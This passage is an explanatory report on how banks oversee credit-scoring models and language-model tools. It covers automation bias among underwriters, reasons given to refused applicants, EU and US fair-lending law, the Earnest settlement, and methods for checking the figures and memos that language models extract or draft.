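Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough scrutiny. In lending, it would mean that an underwriter approves or refuses a loan because the software suggested it, even when the file contains a good reason to disagree. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reviews research from several fields and concludes that people frequently rely too much on models, including when the models are wrong. Explaining a model's output to people makes them more likely to accept it, whether or not it is correct. People also have trouble judging the model's accuracy and their own.

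Bankers sometimes ignore models. Harding and Vasconcelos cite a 2020 study by Carter and Hersh, who worked with a large bank to predict loan performance. They found that most managers did not change their beliefs when they saw the algorithm's results.

In the largest recent experiment with professionals, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The participants made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either an AI system designed to be fair or a generic one that discriminated. They were equally likely to follow either system's advice, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic system. The fair system reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality.

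Participants followed the advice in about 55 percent of cases. EU Policy Lab (2024), a team within the Commission, wrote that the overseers had "largely ignored AI advice". In its later summary, EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that they were just as likely to follow an unfair system as a fair one. The two descriptions are compatible because, if a decision has two possible answers, a person who never looks at the advice will still agree with it about half the time. The main failure was therefore that participants rejected advice from the fair system as often as from the unfair one, not that they obeyed blindly.

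That failure probably carries over to trained underwriters, because an underwriter sees one application at a time. If a model refuses 12 percent of equally creditworthy German applicants and 18 percent of Italian ones, the difference appears only when somebody compares results across many files. The 55 percent agreement rate is much less transferable because it comes from an experiment. In the participants' own jobs, a manager might demand a page of explanation for every disagreement, or the underwriter could phone the applicant.

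*The Power of Disagreement* used a field experiment with real loan officers to study how people and algorithms work together in evaluating loans. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), an interview with one of the researchers, Tian Lu of Arizona State University, reports that officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically. This is promising for banks, because asking staff to question recommendations costs far less than building a new model. But the gain might not last once the request becomes a routine part of training, and encouraging disagreement will only help officers who have a basis for disagreeing.

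A bank can test whether its underwriters reject the right recommendations by putting 100 test files into the normal queue, 50 with a sound recommendation and 50 with a fault that a careful reader could find, such as an income with an extra zero. An underwriter who rejects 30 of the faulty recommendations and 5 of the sound ones is improving the decisions. One who rejects 15 of each is doing no better than chance, even though her 30 overrides would look healthy in a monthly report.

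Fatigue could also keep underwriters from telling good loans from bad ones. In the car-loan study, underwriters did worse as loans became more complex, which is consistent with limited attention, but the study did not measure how long each underwriter had been working. A bank that assigns files at random could compare an underwriter's decisions on her fifth file of the day with those on her fortieth. If she reverses 40 percent of recommended refusals in the morning and 20 percent in the late afternoon, differences between applicants are unlikely to explain the drop, because random assignment makes the two groups similar on average. Fatigue may explain it, or she may have stopped phoning employers because their offices had closed.

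### Sending only uncertain cases to people

If review helps in some files and hurts in others, a natural proposal is to automate decisions when the model's confidence is high and send the rest to people. Sargeant and colleagues examine a version they call selective abstention, in which a person makes every decision but does not see the model's uncertain predictions. Their alternative, selective friction, shows every prediction and adds a yellow warning flag to the uncertain ones.

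They measure uncertainty by entropy. For a PD of *p*, this is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy is 0 when the PD is 0 or 100 percent and reaches its maximum of 1 at a PD of 50 percent. At our applicant's PD of 4 percent, it is 0.24. A bank using this measure would choose a threshold, say 0.7, and treat every prediction with higher entropy as uncertain.

For a bank, this threshold would pick out the wrong applicants. An entropy above 0.7 corresponds to a PD between about 19 and 81 percent. The bank in the earlier example breaks even at 11.8 percent, where entropy is only 0.52, so the threshold would miss applicants for whom a little new information could change the decision. Lowering it to 0.42 would include them, but also everyone with a PD up to about 91 percent, hardly any of whom would become good risks after a phone call. Sargeant and colleagues use a simplified model that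 labels each applicant as high or low risk, with the dividing line at 50 percent. That is enough for their legal argument, but a lender should measure uncertainty around its own cut-off.

Entropy also doesn't distinguish uncertainty about whether a borrower will default from uncertainty about the PD estimate itself. For example, two applicants might each have a PD of 10 percent, with the first estimate based on 5,000 similar borrowers and the second on only 20, of whom two defaulted. Their entropy is identical, but the first estimate is probably accurate to within a percentage point, while the second applicant's true PD could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 32 percent. An underwriter can't remove the remaining uncertainty about the first applicant by reading her file, because it depends on things like whether she loses her job next year. The underwriter might learn something useful about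 the second applicant, though, for instance from rent records that the model did not use.

The second applicant is also more likely to belong to a group that lenders have served poorly. This is the basis of the argument that selective referral can increase discrimination. Past exclusion leaves some groups with thin or incomplete credit records, which make the model less certain about them. A rule that refers applicants based only on the model's uncertainty therefore sends more of them to manual review, where decisions take longer and depend more on the individual officer. Two people equally likely to repay get different treatment because the model had more data on people like one of them.

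This may also produce more wrongful refusals, depending on the quality of the review. In a hypothetical example, two groups of applicants would all repay, but one group has long credit histories and the other has short ones. The software wrongly refuses 10 percent of the applicants it decides on by itself and refers the others for human review as shown.

| | Long histories | Short histories |
|---|---|---|
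| Referred to an underwriter | 10% | 40% |
| Wrongly refused, if underwriters refuse 30% of those referred | 12% | 18% |
| Wrongly refused, if underwriters refuse 5% of those referred | 9.5% | 8% |

People with short histories fare much worse than others when review is poor, even though every underwriter applies the same standard to everyone, and slightly better when review is good. In both cases, four times as many of them have to wait for human review, which Sargeant and colleagues regard as a disadvantage in itself.

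The field experiments give some idea of which row to expect. The car lender's underwriters were weakest on complex loans, so a bank that refers difficult files without providing new information risks the first result. The trade creditors did best on private companies with little public information, so the second result is possible where reviewers have information the model lacks. A consumer bank can make it more likely by asking applicants with short credit histories for bank statements or rent receipts as soon as the system refers them.

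Sargeant and colleagues conclude that hiding the prediction and showing it with a warning flag both risk unlawful discrimination in the UK, but that the flag is legally preferable because the underwriter can still see the prediction. They do not claim to have shown that the flag improves decisions. An underwriter who sees it might read the application more carefully, or she might treat it as a reason to refuse, which would harm the same applicants as hiding the prediction does. Hiding the prediction prevents her from simply copying it, but if she has only a thin credit record to go on, she would be guessing with less information than the bank already had.

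A bank could test this with its own staff by randomly assigning uncertain files to two groups, showing the prediction with a flag in one and hiding it in the other. It would need about 3,200 approved loans in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between default rates of 10 and 8 percent, assuming defaults are independent. It would also have to wait three years for the loans to finish, and it would still not know how the refused applicants would have repaid. Test files with planted faults would give a rough answer within weeks, but only about the kinds of fault the bank planted.

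## Reasons, appeals and equal treatment for refused applicants

A refused applicant may know something that neither the model nor an underwriter could find in her file, for example that the missed payments on her credit report belong to her sister. She can correct this only if the bank tells her what it relied on and someone there has the power to change the decision. She can't know whether the bank turns down people like her more often than others, because finding that out requires comparing thousands of applications.

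### What a US lender must tell her

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) is the main US law against discrimination in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, writes the rules under it, known as Regulation B. A lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses her, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell her she can ask for them. The lender usually has the same duty when it closes an account or worsens its terms.

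FinRegLab explains that a lender can't meet its duty to give reasons by writing that the applicant failed its internal standards or scored too low. The lender also can't omit a principal reason because its link to repayment looks odd or because the applicant can't change it, as with an old bankruptcy. The lender doesn't have to explain why a factor matters, and regulators discourage listing more than four or five reasons because people stop reading long lists.

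The notice must also give reasons that come from policy rules. If our applicant fails the 45 percent cap because her bank assumes she will use her whole card limit, the notice has to mention her debts relative to her income, even though her PD of 4 percent was good enough.

A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when the lender used a credit report. The notice must then name the bureau and explain how to get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes. If the lender used a credit score, the notice must also give the score and the key factors that lowered it. These factors can differ from the reasons for the refusal. Our applicant's notice might give her debt-to-income ratio as the reason she was turned down and high card use as the reason her score is only 660. She could easily conclude that she only needs to pay off the card.

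In 2022 and 2023 the CFPB issued two circulars warning lenders that using a complicated algorithm did not excuse vague reasons, and that they could not simply choose the nearest item on the government's sample list. It withdrew both in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the bureau called the withdrawals "not necessarily final" and said it would reduce its enforcement to what statutes require. The duty to give specific and accurate reasons still applies because it comes from ECOA and Regulation B, but a lender that gives poor reasons now faces less risk of CFPB enforcement. Other federal regulators and the states can still act.

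### Turning a score into reasons

The reasons for a refusal are fairly easy to find in a logistic regression because its weights are fixed. In a tree model, inputs interact, so the bank needs a way to work out how much each one contributed to the refusal. Some lenders first tried building a simpler model that imitated the complex one and explaining the simpler model instead. FinRegLab reports that practitioners now widely regard this approach as too inaccurate for adverse action notices.

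Many lenders use Shapley values, which were developed in game theory to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among its contributors. For a credit model, the analyst takes the difference between an applicant's prediction and that of a reference group, and divides it among the applicant's inputs.

For example, an applicant with a PD of 16 percent might differ from a reference group with a PD of 4 percent only in her recent missed payments and high card use. Giving the reference group her missed payments alone raises its PD to 8 percent, and giving it her card use alone raises it to 6 percent. Giving it both raises its PD to 16 percent, because the model assigns extra risk to the combination.

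If the analyst changes the missed payments first, they add 4 points and card use adds the other 8. In the opposite order, card use adds 2 points and missed payments add 10. The Shapley value is the average over both orders, so missed payments get 7 points and card use gets 5, which together make up the gap of 12. For any number of inputs *n*, the value for input *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

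where *N* is the full set of inputs, *S* is a set of inputs that the analyst has already switched to the applicant's values, and *v*(*S*) is the model's average prediction with the rest left as they are in the reference group. With 20 inputs, the sum has more than half a million terms for each input, so software takes shortcuts. One popular version uses the structure of tree models to get the values faster and more accurately than general methods do. The choice of tool matters. In research with Stanford economists, FinRegLab found that some explanation tools reliably identified the inputs behind individual predictions and others didn't.

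The reasons for a refusal also depend on what the applicant's scores are compared with. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for her payment record and 30 for the length of her credit history. Applicants who barely pass average 30 and 45, so she falls 10 points short of them on payment record and 15 on history, and her short history is the main reason. The maximum scores are 60 and 55, which put her 40 and 25 points short, and her payment record becomes the main reason. Official guidance describes comparing applicants with the average for those who barely pass or for all applicants, and it allows similar methods. Some lenders use the maximum scores because the reasons then stay the same when the cut-off moves. Two lenders using the same model could therefore refuse the same applicant and give accurate reasons in different orders.

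### Grouping and testing the reasons

A machine-learning model may use many versions of the same fact. In FinRegLab's example, a refused applicant has missed payments on bank cards and store cards, and the model counts both over 30 days and over 90 days. These four inputs have the highest Shapley values, so a notice listing the top four would give the same reason four times and leave out her card use, unsecured debt and bankruptcy.

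The lender groups related inputs under one reason, adds up their Shapley values and ranks the reasons by their totals. Some other explanation methods produce values that cannot be added in this way.

| Reason | Values of separate inputs | Group total | Total after substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many recent missed card payments | 0.20, 0.20, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Card use too high | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
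| Unsecured balances too high | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Recent bankruptcies | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Lenders can group inputs too broadly. If this lender put all eight inputs under "poor credit history", the total would be 1.1 and the applicant would learn almost nothing from the single reason in the notice. FinRegLab also warns against combining facts from different sources. Someone whose debt-to-income ratio is wrong needs to know whether to call the credit bureau about the debt or send the bank a payslip.

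A stated reason can also get the direction of a factor wrong. If the model lowered an applicant's score because she hardly used her card, "card use too high" is false. The lender can write separate reasons for high and low use, or restrict the model so that low use never lowers a score, which may make the model less accurate.

The last column of the table comes from a substitution test. The analyst picks one of the lender's best applicants at random, copies that person's missed-payment figures into the refused applicant's record and rescores it. Here the good applicant has missed no payments, so all four values fall to zero, the predicted risk drops and the reason disappears from the list. The analyst repeats this with other good applicants and with each of the other reasons. She should also test reasons left off the notice, because the ranking is probably wrong if one of them improves the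 score more than a listed reason does.

The Shapley value for card use rises from 0.20 to 0.23 after the substitution, although the applicant's balances have not changed. This can happen when inputs interact, because the Shapley value of one input can also depend on the others.

FinRegLab acknowledges that the test does not provide a perfect ground truth, because risk can be spread over related inputs in different groups. The altered record may also describe a rare kind of applicant, such as someone with a recent bankruptcy and a card balance at 101 percent of the limit but no late card payments. The model may have had few such people to learn from. The test also checks the reasons only against the model, so a reason based on missed payments would pass even if those payments belonged to the applicant's sister. A better score does not guarantee approval, since it may still be below the cut-off.

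None of this works when a person made the decision. If an underwriter refuses our applicant because she thinks the employer's letter is forged, the Shapley values accurately explain the model's score, but the score didn't cause the refusal. The bank needs to record the underwriter's own reason when she decides.

### European rights to a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The article makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. A lender relying on the contract or consent exception must still let applicants obtain human intervention,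 give their side and contest the result.

Lenders buy many of their scores, so it can be unclear who made the decision. After a lender refused a German woman credit, she asked the credit bureau SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the weights, arguing that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Without that ruling, the bureau would owe the applicant no explanation and the lender would be unable to give one.

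The court did not define "strongly". A bank that refuses everybody below a minimum bureau score almost certainly relies strongly on it, while a bank that uses the score only to benchmark its own model does not. If the score is one of forty inputs, the answer probably depends on how often a low score leads to refusal regardless of the other inputs. Adding an underwriter who nearly always follows the score shouldn't help the lender much.

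In February 2025, the court ruled on what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The judges held that she was entitled to an understandable account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet this requirement, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims trade secrecy, it has to show the disputed material to the regulator or court, which then weighs secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

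Under the stricter way of counting her card, our applicant's payments come to about $2,282 a month, and the cap is $2,250. In an American notice, the lender could tell her that her debts are too high for her income. In an explanation like the one the European judges suggested, the lender could add that she would have passed the cap if her monthly payments had been $33 lower. That is much more useful to her, though harder to produce for a tree model, in which dozens of different changes might be enough to reverse the refusal.

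The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive gives consumers a stronger right from November 20, 2026. When a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for human intervention, which includes a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to express her view, and a review of both the assessment and the lending decision. A lender that refuses her must tell her about these rights. "Involves" is broader than the GDPR's "solely", so a lender can't avoid the duty by having a clerk confirm each result. The directive covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but not loans secured on homes, and it does not entitle anyone to a loan.

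The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. The duties for high-risk systems include good data, record-keeping and oversight by people who understand the system's limits and can override it. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers have postponed them to December 2, 2027. For about a year, consumers will be able to demand a human review from lenders whose systems don't yet have to meet the Act's standards for human oversight. Company loans fall outside this category because it covers only the creditworthiness of individuals.

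In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement".

### Reconsidering a case and repeating a score

A right to human review is worth little if the reviewer only reruns the model on the same data. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant because software misread her weekly pay of $1,154 as a monthly figure. If she appeals, a reviewer who sees an income of $1,154 in the file and reruns the model will get the same answer, and can truthfully write that a person looked at the case.

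A reviewer compares the figure with the payslip, corrects it, and runs the score and the policy rules again. She approves the loan if both are now satisfactory. Any reviewer needs the documents and the authority to reverse the decision. It also helps if somebody else made the original decision, because most people dislike finding their own mistakes.

Some appeals contain facts that the model has no input for. An applicant may show that she missed two payments while in hospital and has since gone back to work. Rescoring will not help her, because the record of missed payments is accurate, so the reviewer has to judge whether the explanation makes them a poor guide to whether she will repay. Approving her is then an override, and the bank should record it and track the loan as it would for any other override. A refusal after a full check can also be a proper reconsideration, as long as the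 reviewer was free to approve the loan.

The share of appeals that succeed is as ambiguous as an override rate, but managers can learn a lot from why decisions were reversed. If ten people win their appeals because the software confused weekly and monthly pay, the bank should look for everyone else affected by the same fault. Most refused applicants never appeal, and those who do are probably more confident and have more time, so a bank that corrects only the appealed cases will leave the mistake in place for the others.

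US law is weaker on this point. ECOA entitles our applicant to reasons for the refusal but not to a second decision by a person. She can dispute an error in her credit report with the credit bureau, which normally has 30 days to investigate, and many lenders voluntarily reconsider applications.

### What a gap in approval rates means

An applicant can contest her own refusal, but only the bank, a regulator or a researcher with the data can see how groups compare. Suppose a bank approves 60 percent of applicants in group A and 45 percent in group B. The ratio is

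$$\frac{45\%}{60\%}=0.75$$

Lenders often compare this figure with 0.8, a rule of thumb that US agencies adopted for employment tests in 1978. A lower ratio is a reason to investigate, though neither number has special authority in lending law. Sample size also matters. With 100 applicants in each group, a gap of 15 percentage points or more would arise by chance about one time in thirty if the bank's process favoured neither group. With 1,000 in each, chance is no longer a serious explanation for a gap that large.

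A real gap in approval rates can have several causes. Suppose the bank approves 75 percent of applicants whose PD is below some level and 25 percent of those above it, with the same rates for both groups. If 70 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B have a low PD, the bank approves 60 percent of group A and 45 percent of group B. The ratio of the two approval rates is 0.75, even though the bank has treated people with the same PD alike.

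That defence depends on the PDs being equally accurate for both groups. Analysts can check this by comparing default rates among borrowers with the same PD. If loans with a PD of 10 percent default 10 percent of the time in group A but only 6 percent of the time in group B, the model overstates group B's risk, and some of the people the bank refused would have been good customers. As in any back-test, this check leaves out refused applicants from both groups.

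A ratio of the two groups' approval rates near 1 does not rule out discrimination. The bank could approve both groups at equal rates but charge one group more, or refuse that group's safest applicants and accept its riskiest. Overall approval rates would also hide discrimination against one group at one branch if another branch favored that group.

Outside mortgages, American lenders generally may not ask applicants for their race, so analysts estimate it from surnames and neighbourhoods. These estimates are often wrong for individuals, which can make a gap between groups look smaller or larger than it is.

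### Looking for a less discriminatory model

Two models can predict default about equally well but lead to different applicants being approved, so a bank can train many versions and compare their accuracy and their approval rates for each group. Developers might remove an input that adds little accuracy but widens the gap between groups, limit its effect on the model's output, or add a penalty during training for unequal results. The bank uses the group label to compare versions, but not as an input to the final model.

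Suppose each group has 5,000 applicants and every version approves 5,250 people in total. The profit figures use the same gain and loss per loan as before.

| Model | Approved in A | Approved in B | Ratio | Defaults | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 60% | 45% | 0.75 | 210 | $2.77 million |
| First alternative | 58% | 47% | 0.81 | 213 | $2.75 million |
| Second alternative | 54% | 51% | 0.94 | 260 | $2.43 million |

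The first alternative costs the bank an estimated $20,000 or so, but its three extra defaults could easily be due to chance, so it may cost nothing. It is hard to see a business reason for preferring the current model. The second costs $340,000, and its 50 extra defaults also harm the borrowers, many of whom are probably in the group the change was meant to help.

As with any search through many models, developers should test the selected model on loans that were not used to select it. The default figures for newly approved people are still only estimates.

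Critics also object on principle to what they see as a decision influenced by race. The first alternative approves 100 fewer members of group A than the original model would have, and the developers chose it partly because of its results by group. Supporters reply that nobody was entitled to the first model the developers happened to build, and that the same rules apply to each applicant whichever model the bank picks. This disagreement is now part of the argument over federal law.

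### Where US federal law stands

Lawyers distinguish disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, for example by refusing applicants because they are Black. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group more than others without enough justification. The typical case was the use of an input that screened out far more Black applicants and predicted default no better than a less harmful alternative would have.

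Until this year, Regulation B included an "effects test" for neutral lending practices that disproportionately harmed a protected group. A lender could defend such a practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need and that no less disparate means could reasonably meet that need as well. The search for alternative models grew largely out of the second requirement.

The CFPB has now removed the test. It published its final rule on April 22, 2026, with effect from July 21. GAO, the government's audit office, confirms both dates in its report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). The CFPB states in the official text that ECOA "does not authorize disparate-impact liability". The law firm Husch Blackwell (2026) reports that the bureau had never taken this position in nearly 50 years and that it adopted the rule as proposed despite roughly 64,500 comments, most of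 them opposed.

The case for the change rests mainly on the statute's wording. ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, and according to KPMG (2026), the CFPB concludes that this phrase does not refer to an action's effects. The Justice Department reached the same conclusion in a legal opinion for the Federal Trade Commission, which also enforces ECOA. Its lawyers pointed out that the Supreme Court does not read disparate impact into anti-discrimination laws by default and has accepted it in only a few. Supporters also fear that lenders facing claims based on statistics will quietly adjust their decisions by race to make the numbers look better.

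The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, considers this reading plainly wrong and cites 50 years of contrary authority from Congress, courts and regulators. The old wording, from 1977, recorded that Congress had intended an effects test. The group attributes the change to an April 2025 executive order directing agencies across the government to drop disparate impact. A practical argument for keeping the effects test is that a model with a thousand inputs can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it, and a rule against intentional discrimination alone gives lenders little reason to check for this.

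Both sides claim more certainty than the case law supports, because the Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims. In 2005 one federal appeals court assumed that it does without resolving the point, and a year later another declined to express an opinion. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) points out that it remains unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB. Federal judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, so a private plaintiff can still argue that ECOA allows these claims, but may lose.

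A federal regulator is unlikely to bring a disparate-impact case over our applicant's personal loan. If she applied for a mortgage, the Fair Housing Act would also apply, and the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under that law in 2015. According to KPMG, the CFPB notes that its rule leaves the housing law and state laws unchanged. Disparate treatment is still illegal for every kind of loan, so a lender that stops comparing approval rates may miss evidence of it, such as an underwriter who asks only Hispanic applicants for a second payslip.

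### The Earnest settlement

On July 10, 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general's office announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company, over its use of AI models and other lending practices. The details are in the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*. Earnest denied the allegations and admitted nothing, and no court ruled on them.

Several allegations concern staff discretion. Earnest's written policy required a senior credit officer or committee to approve any departure from a model's recommendation, but the office alleged that in practice underwriters could override the models on both approvals and prices until 2018. Earnest had no written policy on how to make exceptions and no practice for recording them. A five-page appendix listed factors to consider but didn't explain how to weigh them. An underwriter could give a discount to someone with a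 job at a top law firm, and some applicants in similar financial positions got different results. According to the office, staff discussed individual underwriters' biases in internal messages.

The settlement document contains no count of overrides and no approval rates by race, so an outsider can't calculate a ratio or tell how much harm the discretion did. The allegations illustrate why a bank needs reason codes. Without those codes, Earnest would have struggled to show that its exceptions were fair, even if they were.

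The office also objected to Earnest's refinancing model, which until September 2017 used the average default rate at the applicant's college as an input. Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than White applicants to lose points for it, which the office treated as disparate impact. A college's default rate may help predict repayment, but a critic could object that using it judges a borrower by her classmates when her own income and payment record are available. Under a separate rule, in force until June 2023, Earnest automatically refused applicants who had neither citizenship nor a green card.

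The most mundane allegations concern the notices. When Earnest's staff refused someone by hand, they chose up to three reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu lacked reasons that had counted against applicants, including some of the education inputs, so staff picked something else. Better explanation methods would not have fixed the missing menu items. Earnest later used a model to generate reasons automatically. When it sometimes failed to produce one, an employee had to supply a reason without being able to see why the model had refused the applicant.

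Under the settlement, Earnest must test its models, automatic refusal rules and any human underwriting every year for compliance with fair-lending law. It must control overrides, document underwriting decisions, keep the records for four years, and be able to check the accuracy of each reason on every notice. It also agreed to stop using college default rates and school rankings.

The CFPB's new rule would weaken the federal part of a similar case about college default rates. It would not affect the complaint about inaccurate reasons, which does not depend on disparate impact. Massachusetts also relied on its own consumer protection law throughout.

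The office claimed that Earnest designed its later model for new student loans, at least in part, to reproduce decisions from the refinancing business, where underwriters had exercised considerable discretion. If so, limiting overrides in 2018 would not have removed the underwriters' preferences from later decisions, because the model would have kept applying them without any override appearing in the records.

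## Internal underwriting tools and customer-facing AI compared

Our applicant's bank used a fixed credit model to give her a PD of 4 percent. Suppose the bank also uses a language model to copy figures from customers' documents into loan files and draft memos for its commercial lenders, and a chatbot to answer questions about loans on its website. The bank has to check these three systems in different ways, even though people may call them all AI.

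| | Credit model | Internal language model | Public chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the inputs | Applicants, credit bureaus and the bank, in set fields | Staff, often using borrowers' documents | Anyone, in any words |
| Possible outputs | A probability | Extracted figures, summaries and draft memos | Almost any text |
| Who can see an error first | An analyst, often years later | The employee who uses the output | The customer |
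| Is the version fixed? | Yes, until staff replace it | Only if the bank or its vendor freezes it | Only if somebody freezes both the model and the pages it draws on |
| Can a later outcome score it? | Yes, for loans the bank made | Rarely | Rarely |
| What a wrong answer can commit the bank to | A bad loan or a mistaken refusal | Nothing until somebody relies on it | Paying for what it told the customer |

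The credit model is the easiest to test, but its errors can do the most damage. A fault that raises PDs may lead the bank to reject thousands of good applicants before anyone notices. A chatbot's mistakes reach customers immediately, although customers may not recognise them.

Much of the work banks give to internal tools is clerical. Gabe Nachand of the advisory firm Baker Tilly lists refreshing credit scores, updating property values and matching terms within loan documents (quoted in Lugo, 2026, *Banks are using AI to review loans*). He was describing how banks estimate losses on existing loans, but underwriting new ones involves similar tasks.

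### Why repayment can't score a paragraph

Back-testing works for probabilities of default (PDs) because each one estimates the chance of an event that later happens or doesn't. If a chatbot tells an applicant that she can repay early without a fee, that answer is already right or wrong when she reads it, regardless of whether she later defaults.

Repayment is also a poor test of a memo's accuracy. Suppose the language model reports a manufacturer's debt as $3 million instead of $30 million. The company may repay anyway, and the bank will record a good loan. Another memo may be entirely accurate, and the borrower may still default after a fire.

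A bank could still measure the tool's effect on its lending by giving drafts to a random half of its underwriters and comparing default rates. But a reliable comparison would take thousands of loans, more than most corporate lenders make. By the time the loans matured, the vendor would probably have replaced the model.

Some chatbot answers are predictions that the bank can test. If the chatbot tells visitors they would probably qualify, the bank can check how many of those who apply get approved. It can't do this for visitors the chatbot discouraged. Most of them never apply, so the missing-outcomes problem also arises before the application stage.

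Extracted figures are in one respect easier to check than PDs, because the right answer is already in the document and a checker can mark the tool's work the same day.

### Checking extracted figures

Suppose the tool extracts 40 fields from each loan file and gets each one right 99 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the share of files with no errors is

$$0.99^{40}\approx 0.67$$

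About one file in three therefore contains at least one wrong figure. For 95 percent of files to be error-free, the tool would need to get each field right about 99.87 percent of the time.

Errors are probably not independent, because a blurred scan can spoil several fields at once. If errors always came in groups of four, an average of 0.4 per file would mean that only 10 percent of files contained any. The bank therefore can't work out from a vendor's 99 percent accuracy figure how many files need correcting or which fields are wrong. A wrong income matters more than a misspelt street name because it can move an applicant across the 45 percent cap, so the bank should measure accuracy separately for the fields that affect decisions.

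To correct these errors, a clerk usually compares the fields with the documents, but she will miss some, especially if she checks 40 fields and usually finds nothing. Catching half of the errors raises the share of files without errors from 67 to 82 percent, and catching nine in ten raises it to 96 percent.

Ordinary software can find some errors with less effort. On a bank statement, the opening balance plus deposits minus withdrawals should equal the closing balance. A payslip from the twentieth week of the year that shows weekly pay of $1,154 should show about $23,080 for the year to date. If the tool has recorded the $1,154 as monthly pay, the year-to-date figure will be far too high for that rate, and the software can send the file to a person. This check would have caught the misread payslip in the earlier example before the bank refused the applicant.

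The bank could also run two different extraction tools and have a clerk check only the fields where they disagree. If each tool is wrong 1 percent of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on the same field only once in 10,000. The clerk would still have to check at least one field in about 55 percent of files. The tools may also misread a smudged digit in the same way, in which case the clerk won't check that field.

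A checker can estimate the error rate by comparing a random sample of fields with the originals. For 95 percent of files to be free of errors, the rate must be below 0.13 percent. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would take a sample of about 2,300 fields with no errors.

### Checking drafted text

A memo has no single right answer to compare it with, so banks need other checks. They can require a link from each factual statement to the page it came from. A reader can then quickly catch an invented figure, or a real figure that the tool has attached to the wrong year. The reader still has to open the links, because a link may lead to a genuine page that does not support the statement.

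Links can't reveal omissions. Suppose one customer buys 60 percent of the manufacturer's output, the company discloses this only in a note near the end of its accounts, and the draft memo leaves it out. Every sentence in the memo may be true and properly linked, but the credit committee still won't know about the largest risk in the loan.

To find omissions, someone has to read the source documents without relying on the draft. The bank could choose 20 memos a month at random and ask an officer who has not seen them to list the important facts from the documents. A colleague would then compare the list with the memo and count wrong figures, unsupported statements and omissions separately. If one memo in ten omits something important, a sample of 20 has an 88 percent chance of including at least one such memo. If the rate is one in fifty, the chance is only 33 percent, so a month with no omissions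 found is weak evidence that they are rare.

There is usually much less evidence about the language side of a system than about its credit model, as an academic prototype illustrates. *CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) combines a tree model with a search tool for lending policy, a database tool and software agents that route questions to the right component. A person makes the final decision. Tiwari trained the tree model on Lending Club loans from 2007 to 2016 and tested it on 56,311 loans from 2018, where its AUC was 0.71.

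The other components had far smaller tests. Old loans already have recorded outcomes, but someone has to write and mark each test question for a language tool. The policy search was tested on 28 questions, and its best method ranked the right passage first for about 93 percent of them. The routing software chose correctly in 43 of 45 cases. The database tool got all six cases right, but six successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 61 percent. For the combined output, Tiwari used a single applicant and checked that the components were present and valid.

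### Language models as underwriters

A bank could use a language model instead of a credit model to make the lending decision. FinRegLab reported that banks rarely do this, but the practice may spread. According to the law firm Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), the OCC wrote in a spring 2026 report that banks "may consider expanding their use" of generative and agentic AI for material financial decisions.

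In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) tested five language models, all current in July 2024, for bias by asking each to set mortgage rates for 197 simulated applicants. The prompt gave the applicant's income, credit score, loan amount, debt-to-income ratio and loan-to-value ratio. They ran every application twice, changing only whether it described the applicant as Black or white. In another version, they replaced the applicant's race with a university, either Howard, a historically Black university, or Brigham Young, which has very few Black students.

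The gaps in the table are in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. A positive gap means a higher average rate for the Black applicant or the Howard graduate.

| Model | Gap when race stated | Applicants whose rate changed | Gap when university named | Applicants whose rate changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 5 | 22% | 4 | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 32 | 17% | 16 | 14% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 14 | 23% | 1 | 11% |
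| Command R | 23 | 35% | 12 | 51% |
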